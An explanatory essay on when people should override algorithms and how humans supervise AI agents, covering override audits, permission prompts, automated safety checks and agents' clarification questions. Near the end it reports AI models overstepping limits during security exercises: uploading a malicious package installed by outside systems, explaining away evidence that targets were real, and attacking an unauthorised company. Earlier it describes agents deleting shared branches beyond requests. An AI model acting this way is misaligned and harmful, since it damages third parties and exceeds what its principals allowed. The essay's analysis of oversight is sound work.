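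When the algorithm's probability is .50, even a weak clue is enough to tip the decision, whereas at .90 only strong evidence should reverse it. Routing by confidence therefore lets people use weak clues in uncertain cases but stops them from overriding a confident prediction, even when they know of something as decisive as a broken leg.

In this experiment, asking people about the cases where the AI was confident would have added almost nothing to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula with both the AI's probability and a person's own assessment of every statement could have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for routing.

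That result carries over poorly to jobs where people have private facts. The participants were members of the public who checked encyclopedia statements with a search engine and had no private sources to consult. The formula also received only their probabilities, not the facts behind them, so it could not distinguish someone who had found decisive proof from someone who was just overconfident if both answered zero. Broken-leg cases would also barely affect average accuracy, even if missing one did serious harm.

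An organisation can keep most of the benefit of routing by asking people for judgments only when the AI is unsure, while accepting facts from them at any time. The deletion agent could handle confident cases without asking anyone, but the lawyer could still place a hold on any folder, however confident the agent was. This works only if the lawyer knows which folders the agent may delete and has time to act before it does.

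### Recommending only in some cases

A less restrictive version of routing leaves every decision with a person but changes when the algorithm gives advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, knowing only the role the applicant had applied for. The algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Every applicant for an Engineering role was good, compared with 60% in Sales and 40% in Communications, so "Engineering" was a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked. Used well, either the role or the personality type alone would give 76% correct decisions.

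| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Tuned to Sales and Communications, for every applicant | 81.6% |
| Tuned in the same way, but withheld for two types | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations did better than giving the algorithm's best prediction every time. But the highest score came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation and was tuned on the assumption that people would ignore it for Engineering. For example, most applicants of one personality type were good, so the ordinary algorithm recommended hiring them. But most of those outside Engineering were bad, so the tuned algorithm recommended rejecting everyone of that type, leaving participants to hire the engineers despite the recommendation.

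Participants who saw the tuned recommendations overrode 26% of them, compared with 20% for the ordinary predictions, and still made better decisions. They often overrode the advice for Engineering applicants, and were right to do so. A 10% cap would have stopped many of these overrides.

The game made the decisive fact unusually easy to use. Participants could consult a chart showing how role and personality type determined quality. The percentages also imply that ten of the 25 applicants were engineers, whereas a broken leg might turn up once in 2,000 cases. Tuning the advice in this way is risky where overseers might miss the fact, because the company loses a good applicant whenever a manager follows the algorithm's recommendation on an engineer of that personality type.

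## How can an organisation tell whether its overrides carry information?

The tuned recommendations in the hiring game worked because the researchers knew which fact was decisive and that people would use it. A real organisation has to learn this from its own records. Meehl proposed a way to do so in 1957. Clinicians would state how confident they were in every prediction, and someone would later check how often they had been right when they were very confident and disagreed with the formula. The clinic would let them override the formula only if those predictions proved reliable.

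*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* distinguishes between people's general level of confidence and their ability to tell their right decisions from their wrong ones. Meehl's plan requires only that ability. Suppose an overseer is right in 80% of the overrides they claim to be 99% sure of, and in 40% of the rest, which they claim to be 90% sure of. The overseer is badly overconfident, but the organisation can still learn to accept the 99% overrides and refuse the others. If an overseer claims 90% every time and is right 60% of the time, the organisation can't use their stated confidence to decide which overrides to accept.

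Comparisons between people are less useful here. *Periodontal precision* (2025), a pilot study of dentists and dental students, found that participants who were more confident on average were also more accurate on average, with a correlation of .36. That might help a clinic choose which dentists to trust, but it wouldn't help the clinic tell when to trust a particular dentist's decision.

### What to record and compare

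An organisation can start keeping such a record while the algorithm still makes every decision. Before anyone knows the outcome, the log should contain:

- the algorithm's recommendation, its probability and the inputs it used, since databases change later
- the overseer's own prediction and confidence, ideally from before they saw the recommendation
- the reason for any disagreement, and where someone can confirm it
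- the final decision, and what later event would show who was right

Overrides improve yes-or-no decisions if more than half of them are right. The threshold is different if one kind of error is worse than the other. Overrides that fall below the threshold can still carry information. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time, someone who overrides it at random will be right 10% of the time. The overseer in the earlier worked example was right in about 30% of overrides, so they clearly knew something, but they still made decisions worse.

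If well over half of the overrides are right, the organisation can give overseers more discretion, for instance by no longer requiring a second approval. If the share is below half but clearly better than chance, it should make the overseer's view an input to the algorithm, which can learn how much weight to give it. If the overrides are no better than chance, it should reduce discretion. The organisation has to calculate the rate expected by chance from cases similar to the ones overridden, because someone who overrides only predictions with a probability of .55 will be right 45% of the time by chance.

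The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, partly to evaluate the expert judgment used in its design. It does not discuss overrides of individual decisions, and it excludes AI agents.

### How slowly a record builds up

Let p be the share of an overseer's overrides that are right in the long run. The number of overrides needed to tell p from the 50% of a coin-flip is about

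n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking coin-flips for something else to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column below is for an overseer who handles 1,000 cases a year and overrides 2% of them.

| Overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 39 |
| 60% | 194 | 9.7 |
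| 70% | 47 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 20 | 1 |

An overseer who is right 60% of the time is valuable, but at 20 overrides a year, proving it would take nearly ten years, and the organisation will probably have replaced the algorithm by then. Overrides that are almost always right can be proved reliable much sooner, which supports Meehl's plan of testing the most confident ones separately. If five of the 20 overrides each year are highly confident and 80% of those are right, four years are enough.

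An organisation can act before its results are statistically significant. If 30 of the first 50 overrides were right, and nothing else is known about the overseer, there is roughly a 92% chance that the overseer's true success rate is above one half. The poor results in courts and hiring are a reason to start with lower expectations. The organisation should also fix its review dates in advance. Testing at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, and acting on the first significant result, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

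### Combining records

Ten overseers who each make 20 overrides a year produce 200 between them, enough to recognise a 60% success rate within that year. But the combined rate describes each overseer only if they are all about equally good. In the bail study, a court that pooled its judges would have concluded that their overrides did harm, and might have stopped even the few judges whose overrides helped from overriding.

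A compromise is to move each person's result part of the way towards the group average. Suppose that overseers' true success rates average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 overrides each, luck adds a standard deviation of about 11 points. The formula for weighting planners' reports gives an individual's difference from the average a weight of about 0.45. If someone was right 13 times out of 20, or 65%, their estimated true rate is 54%.

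An organisation can also pool overrides that cite the same reason, but this assumes that everyone means the same thing by it. "Pending court case" probably means the same thing to everyone, but one manager may use "customer concern" for a written complaint and another for a rumour. Pooling by type of case assumes that overseers' knowledge is specific to that type, as the car-parts merchants' knowledge was specific to growing products.

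Dividing overrides into more groups creates more chances to mistake luck for information. If an organisation tests 20 reasons whose overrides are all no better than coin-flips, on average one will look different from chance at the 5% level. The organisation should test a promising reason again on new cases before allowing more discretion.

### Testing cases that look the same

A log of overrides omits the decisions on which the overseer and the algorithm agreed. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that uses an expert's decisions whether or not they were overrides. It checks whether those decisions still predict the outcome among cases that look the same to the algorithm. The procedure has four steps:

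1. Pair cases that have the same recorded inputs, or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the swapping many times.
4. Find how often the swapped data contain as few errors as the expert really made.

An expert who uses only the recorded inputs, perhaps with some noise, should do about as well after the swaps as before. If the swapped data nearly always contain more errors than the original data, the expert must have known something else. When the pairs match exactly, the risk of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, such as 5%, plus 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of swapped datasets. Imperfect matches add to this risk. The test does not require a model of how the expert thinks.

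Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to keep in hospital. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates the risk by assigning points for nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted a hospital stay as justified if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

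They formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made no difference, because both had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had kept one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had kept the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of these pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance. They may have known, for instance, who was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No algorithm limited to the same nine facts could have told the two patients in a pair apart.

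Yet only 55% of the doctors' decisions were correct, compared with 79% for a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1%. The test shows that the doctors had useful information, but not whether they or the rule should decide who is admitted.

### Using judgment only where it helps

To decide when to consult the doctors, a hospital needs to know for which patients their information matters. Exact matches are too rare for this. The nine facts divided 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, most of them with only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, used broader groups. They chose a class of simple algorithms and looked for groups within which none of those algorithms could predict much. Formally,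 a group qualifies if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where X is the recorded data, Y the outcome and α a small number. Seven groups were enough for the bleeding patients.

Within each group, a line fitted to past cases then predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment Ŷ. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm in the class,

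squared error with the judgment + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of the algorithm + 2α

Suppose half the patients in a group have the outcome and no algorithm in the class can tell which half. Predicting .5 for everyone gives a squared error of .25. If a doctor picks half the group as having the outcome and is right about 80% of the patients, the covariance between the doctor's judgments and the outcome is .15, and the error falls by 4 × .15² = .09, to .16. In a group where the doctor's judgments are unrelated to the outcome, the fitted line is flat, so the judgments don't change the prediction.

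The proof assumes that someone has found suitable groups and knows the relationships within them exactly. On 724 new patients with bleeding, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error from .144 to .136, though this difference could be due to chance.

The groups were more useful for deciding whom to consult. Under one policy, doctors decided for only one of the seven groups and the algorithm made the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who could have gone home, the share who were kept fell from 77% to 54%. But the policy sent home 2.6% of those who needed care, more than the 1% that clinical guidelines accept. The researchers also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that looked best would probably do less well on new patients.

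In a study of 500 chest X-rays, radiologists and eight algorithms were about equally good overall at detecting a collapsed lung. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung on 148 of the X-rays. Among these patients, three radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of those without the condition but missed 7% to 27% of those with it. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so their contribution came from reading the same images differently, not from private information. An organisation can therefore use such an audit to find useful judgment without learning where it comes from.

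### What the information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much it could improve decisions. Applied to human judgment, the measure is

value = best payoff using the AI's prediction and the person's judgment − best payoff using the AI's prediction alone

They use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so taking one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an AI gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Someone who relies on the AI alone leaves the umbrella at home and loses an average of 30 points a day. A neighbour predicts rain on a quarter of days, and it rains on 60% of those days and 20% of the others. Someone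 who takes the umbrella only when the neighbour predicts rain loses an average of 20 points a day, so the neighbour's judgment is worth 10 points a day.

To estimate how much a person's judgment adds to the AI's prediction, an analyst can fit two models to a log of past cases, one using only the AI's prediction and the other using the person's judgment as well. The analyst then uses each model to pick the decision with the best expected payoff in cases that were not used to fit either model, and compares the results. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of all five AI models they examined.

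The measure assumes ideal use of the information, and people often fall short of that. When the task was to spot faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. A high value for human judgment is therefore a stronger reason to let people enter what they know into the system than to let them override it freely.

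*ComplLLM* (2026) builds on this measure by training language models to find unused information in text. An organisation might apply the method to its overseers' notes to find facts its algorithm lacks.

### Missing outcomes

All of these methods need data on outcomes, but often only one of the possible decisions reveals the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of an employer, who sees how well applicants perform only if it hires them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child-welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they investigate. A bank that approves an applicant below its cutoff will learn whether the person repays, so it can audit its lenient overrides. It can't audit its strict ones, because it usually doesn't learn whether someone it declined would have repaid.

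An analyst could fill the gap by assuming that declined applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from an assumption of this kind. But the assumption is false if loan officers decline people because of private information that predicts default. Making it presupposes that the overrides carry no information, which is what the audit is meant to test. Without it, the data may give only a range of possible answers. The bail study narrowed its own range by comparing judges who had similar defendants but different release rates.

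Comparing overseers doesn't help when they all make the same choice. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some cases are so easy for people to judge that nobody makes the decision that would reveal the outcome. The clearest broken-leg cases may be of this kind. If every loan officer refuses applicants with forged payslips, the bank will have no repayment records for those applicants to show that the officers were right.

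### Altered outcomes and altered records

An override can also change the outcome used to test it. Close supervision may prevent the arrest that would have proved a probation officer right. In the bleeding study, admitting a patient might instead make the decision look right, because the patient could receive urgent treatment in hospital for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home. Specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

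One solution is to check a fact that the override cannot change. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the engineer had let the agent delete the old emails, but anyone can check whether the court case existed when she refused.

Overseers may change their behaviour once the log affects how much discretion they get. They could exaggerate their confidence, but a squared-error score discourages this. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of .21 for reporting 70% and .30 for reporting 100%. They could also improve their success rate by overriding the algorithm mostly when its probability is close to .50. Comparing their results with the algorithm's error rate in similar cases removes that advantage. It is harder to stop people from choosing whichever reason code has the best record, and the code gradually loses its meaning if they do.

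### Random audits and random assignment

Random audits make it riskier to give a false reason. If an auditor checks 5% of overrides, someone who gives 20 false reasons in a year has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. An audit takes little work when the fact is easy to confirm, as with a court case, but much more when the auditor has to visit a family or examine a patient.

Audits should also cover cases where the overseer accepted the recommendation, because a missed broken-leg cue does not appear in a log of overrides. Finding missed cues requires auditing many cases. In the worked example, 400 of the 93,500 cases in which the overseer noticed nothing contained a real cue, so an audit of 500 of these cases would find about two.

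An organisation can learn about missing or altered outcomes by letting the algorithm's recommendation stand in a random share of the cases where an overseer wants to override it. Because the selection is random, the cases where the override goes through and those where it doesn't should differ only in the decision. The car-parts retailer did something similar when it followed its tool in a random 15% of stores.

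Suppose decisions turn out well in 60% of cases when the override goes through and in 40% when it is blocked. Detecting this difference takes about 97 cases of each kind. If the organisation blocks only one override in ten, it needs about 540 overrides, 54 of them blocked. Blocking those 54 means about 11 fewer good decisions. This loss is larger when the overseers are better, and if their overrides are mostly wrong, blocking some of them improves decisions during the experiment.

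Those figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, wrote in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, only to improve its models, would cost too much and could do harm. Banks instead make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid. A court could hardly release a defendant by lottery when the judge has good reason to expect violence, and a company cannot delete evidence to test its engineer. Organisations can limit random assignment to small, reversible decisions, but they will then learn little about overrides in serious cases.

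A milder experiment randomises the advice and leaves every decision with a person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) reports a trial that randomised whether judges received an algorithm's recommendation in each case. The recommendations did not make the judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate. In the earlier bail study, the algorithm did better than most judges. The two studies used different methods, so they may not conflict directly, but a court that relied on either one could easily give its own judges too much or too little discretion.

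## What do people contribute when they supervise AI agents?

Most algorithms in the earlier studies gave one answer per case, such as a risk score or a sales forecast, which a person then accepted or changed. An AI agent carries out a whole task through many small actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and some led to more than 100.

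An overseer can correct a single action, the plan behind it, or the agent's understanding of the task. Because overseers write to the agent in plain language, they can report a fact that no form has a field for, though the agent must then work out what the fact applies to. Unlike a points scale, an agent can also ask for a fact it lacks.

### Aims, surroundings and consequences

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that went further than users wanted, using examples adapted from the company's incident log. When one user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. When another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a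 colleague.

These agents had enough programming skill but lacked facts about what the request was for, which systems other people used and who would lose work. The engineer who refuses to let an agent delete old emails because of a court case has the same kind of private information.

When people supervise AI agents, what they know is harder to separate from what they want than it is in hiring, because each request sets a new aim, and that aim is itself a fact the agent has to learn. Users know their own aims best, but they can be wrong about anything else.

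In the sessions that Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than knowledge of programming. An accountant who had never programmed but could say exactly which rules a script must enforce counted as an expert on that task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An AI model judged both the users' knowledge and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so part of the link between knowledge and success may reflect how clearly people write.

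### Permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts for most subscribers with a second AI model that blocks actions if they look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of the prompts, many probably by reflex.

That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one prompt in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. A better test is whether people stop the actions they should. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous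 commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers also added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Blocking every command that either the check or the testers flagged would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain a change to the product. The testers were also working in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They had no private information, such as knowledge of a lawyer's phone call or of a database that customers were using, and the danger was visible in the command itself, so the experiment measured only their attention. Private information still depends on attention, because an engineer who has stopped reading the prompts will miss the one about a folder she knows something about.

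Anthropic also examined real sessions, where users did have private information about their projects. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which of the two to use, so the two groups may have given the agent different tasks.

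The automated check is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes use permission prompts well.

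In another version, engineers hid the users' messages from the check. The check then missed fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Users' messages are therefore necessary evidence, even when a machine makes the decision.

People might reveal more private information if the prompt stated the assumption behind the action. "Delete this folder?" gives the engineer little reason to think of the lawyer, whereas "Delete this folder, assuming no court case requires it?" mentions the fact that would change the decision. These studies did not test such prompts, and people might learn to click through them too.

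### Reviewing a plan

Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, so users can compare it with what they want without understanding every command. Reviewing a plan also takes one decision instead of dozens. But the report does not say whether the rejections led to better results, and some may only have been requests for small changes.

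The start of a task is a good time to correct a misunderstanding about its aim. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it to the agent at different points in its work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks that required several software tools.

| When the agent received the information | Missing aim | Missing data source |
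|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the expected work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If C(t) is that share at time t, then

value of the information at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

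An agent that has taken 30 actions to build a report on calendar quarters gains little from learning that the user meant financial quarters, because it has to start again. A misunderstood goal affects nearly every action, whereas a missing data source affects only the steps that need it.

The decline was less steep on software repair tasks, where agents that learned the aim after 90% of the expected work still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. A third set of tasks was so hard that timing made no clear difference.

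A user who reviews an agent's plan can't supply facts that nobody yet knows are missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), gave agents database and programming tasks that each contained several gaps or contradictions. On the database tasks, the questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. A plan that an agent writes before exploring will therefore contain assumptions that neither the agent nor the user has noticed.

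### Interruptions and standing instructions

Users can also step in while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one user message), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let every action go ahead automatically rose from about 20% to more than 40%. Experienced users seem to monitor the agent more instead of approving each action, although they may also be attempting harder tasks.

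In 32% of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. An AI model classified the reasons for the interruptions, and the study did not measure how often the interruptions improved the result.

An interruption helps only if the person notices the problem in time. The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes. Few people will watch an agent for that long, so it may have deleted a folder before anyone looks.

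A user writes a standing instruction once, and the system applies it to every later action, even when nobody is watching. An input channel treats a reported fact in much the same way. In Claude Code, an organisation can list the servers and code repositories that belong to it and name actions that the agent must never take. The lawyer's hold on a folder works this way, and it would protect the emails even if the engineer were away.

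People often use standing instructions just to avoid prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Such broad rules contain no facts about the project, and the automated check ignores the broadest ones. Even a factual instruction, such as "This server holds only test data", can go out of date, so each instruction should have an owner and a review date.

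### When is a question worth asking?

Interruptions and standing instructions depend on a person realising that the agent lacks something. An agent can also notice the gap itself and ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that it should first estimate what an answer would be worth:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

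The agent checks whether this value is greater than the burden of interrupting the user. To estimate the value, a language model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, predicts how the user would answer in each case, and works out which action it would choose after each answer.

We can put invented numbers on the earlier deletion agent example. Deleting an unneeded folder gains 1 point, deleting one that somebody needs loses 50, and keeping a folder scores 0. The engineer always knows whether anyone needs a given folder.

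| Chance that someone needs the folder | Best action without asking | Expected points without asking | Expected points after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Delete | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1% | Delete | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10% | Keep | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 60% | Keep | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a question takes 0.1 points of the engineer's attention, the agent should ask in every case but the first. At 1%, it should ask even though it is 99% sure that nobody needs the folder. A rule based only on confidence, like the routing rules for prediction tasks, could easily skip the question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related threshold. The agent scores how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and must ask when the score is above a set level. The score does not directly measure how much harm a mistake would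 do.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Without any tuning, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied a similar rule to household tasks such as making breakfast for someone who wants non-dairy milk. Their agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Part of the gain came from showing the agent examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Language models played the users,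 and real people may answer less patiently.

In a second test, on ambiguous questions, users could correct the agent's answer afterwards. The agent asked fewer questions, because a correction would give it the same information. Relying on later corrections suits a draft or a search better than a permanent deletion. If the company could restore deleted folders from a backup, reducing the penalty for a mistake from 50 points to 2, the value of asking at a 1% risk of a mistake would fall from 0.50 points to 0.02.

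People also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a rule for an agent that will follow whatever answer it gets. It should ask only if

e > κ + ε

where e is the agent's own chance of error, κ is the cost of asking, measured on the same scale as errors, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. If the agent would be wrong 20% of the time, asking costs the equivalent of 5% and the person is wrong 10% of the time, the agent should ask. If the person is wrong 18% of the time, it should not. An agent that weighed the answer against its own evidence could still benefit from a less reliable person.

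Often the agent could find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person and can search old records before asking. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

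With p = .6 and α = .5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the person can answer while the agent continues, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

The best order for a person to answer agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting, so agents that each rank only their own needs will not find it. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' coordination rule reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules. Their model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

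### How well do agents ask?

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

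Trinh and colleagues tested the quality of agents' questions with 300 tasks, each containing three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing. A language model played the human and supplied a missing fact only when the agent asked about it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
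|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These were leading models in early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The tasks were also unusually hard to pass, because an agent had to resolve every gap. An agent that finds each gap 60% of the time, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time. In ordinary work, an agent can fill more of the gaps with a reasonable guess.

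The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked many irrelevant questions about the databases. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models think for longer, the models generally asked fewer questions and seemed to spend the effort on composing an answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that the programming model Qwen 3 Coder often passed up chances to ask, even when critical information was missing, until the researchers required a round of questions.

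Training helped more. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions about real gaps and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. The model found more gaps, asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask, so the number of questions is a poor measure of an agent's skill.

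Agents also asked late, when they asked at all. In 300 sessions that Gulati and colleagues observed, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. By then, information about the aim had lost most of its value on the short tool tasks.

### When the human's information is false

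An agent can receive a false statement through any of these channels. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. This was an honest mistake, because a set-up error had left the internet connection open.

The models received many signs that the statement was wrong. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its steps. It called the real internet an elaborate simulation and assumed that the security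 scanners that installed its package were part of the exercise.

The false statement does not fully explain this behaviour. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be real, but carried on about as often as before. Only an explicit message that the target was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic blames the behaviour on biased reasoning and a reckless drive to finish the task.

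Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise and had consented, because it was reachable and had a similar name to the fictional target. The instructions had not listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

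### What an agent should do with a claim it can check

A user who says "I want the report in French" is stating an aim, and the agent can accept it. A user who says "you may delete the shared files" is giving permission, so the agent needs to know whether the user has the authority to give it and which files it covers. A user who says "this is a simulation" is making a claim about the world, which may be false even if the user sincerely believes it.

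Whether an agent should check a person's claim that it is working in a simulation depends on how much harm it would do if the claim were false. Suppose acting on a real system would do 1,000 times as much harm as acting in a simulation would do good. The agent should then act only if the probability that the system is real is below about 0.1%. If people who say "this is a simulation" are right 99% of the time, that probability is 1%, which is ten times too high, so the agent should check before its first dangerous action, even if nothing has looked suspicious.

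The agent must also accumulate evidence against the claim. Suppose it sees something 50 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. The probability that the system is real rises from 1% to 34%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 96%. If the agent instead explains away each sign and judges the next against the original 1%, it will never get above 34%, however many such signs it sees.

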